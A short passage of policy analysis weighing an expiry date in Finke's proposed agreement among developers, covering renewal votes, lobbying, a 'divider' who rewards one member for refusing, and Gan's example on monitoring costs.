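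An expiry date, such as the five-year limit in Finke's proposal, helps if the reviewer fails to act. A date is easy to verify but a poor measure of whether the danger has passed. Finke also warns that developers who expect the agreement to end can prepare to speed up, and that lobbyists can concentrate on the renewal decision.

A divider can wait for that decision too. If renewal needs everyone's consent, the divider only has to reward one member for refusing, so a majority vote would be safer. Five years may also be too long between reviews. In Gan's basic example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring in less than two years.
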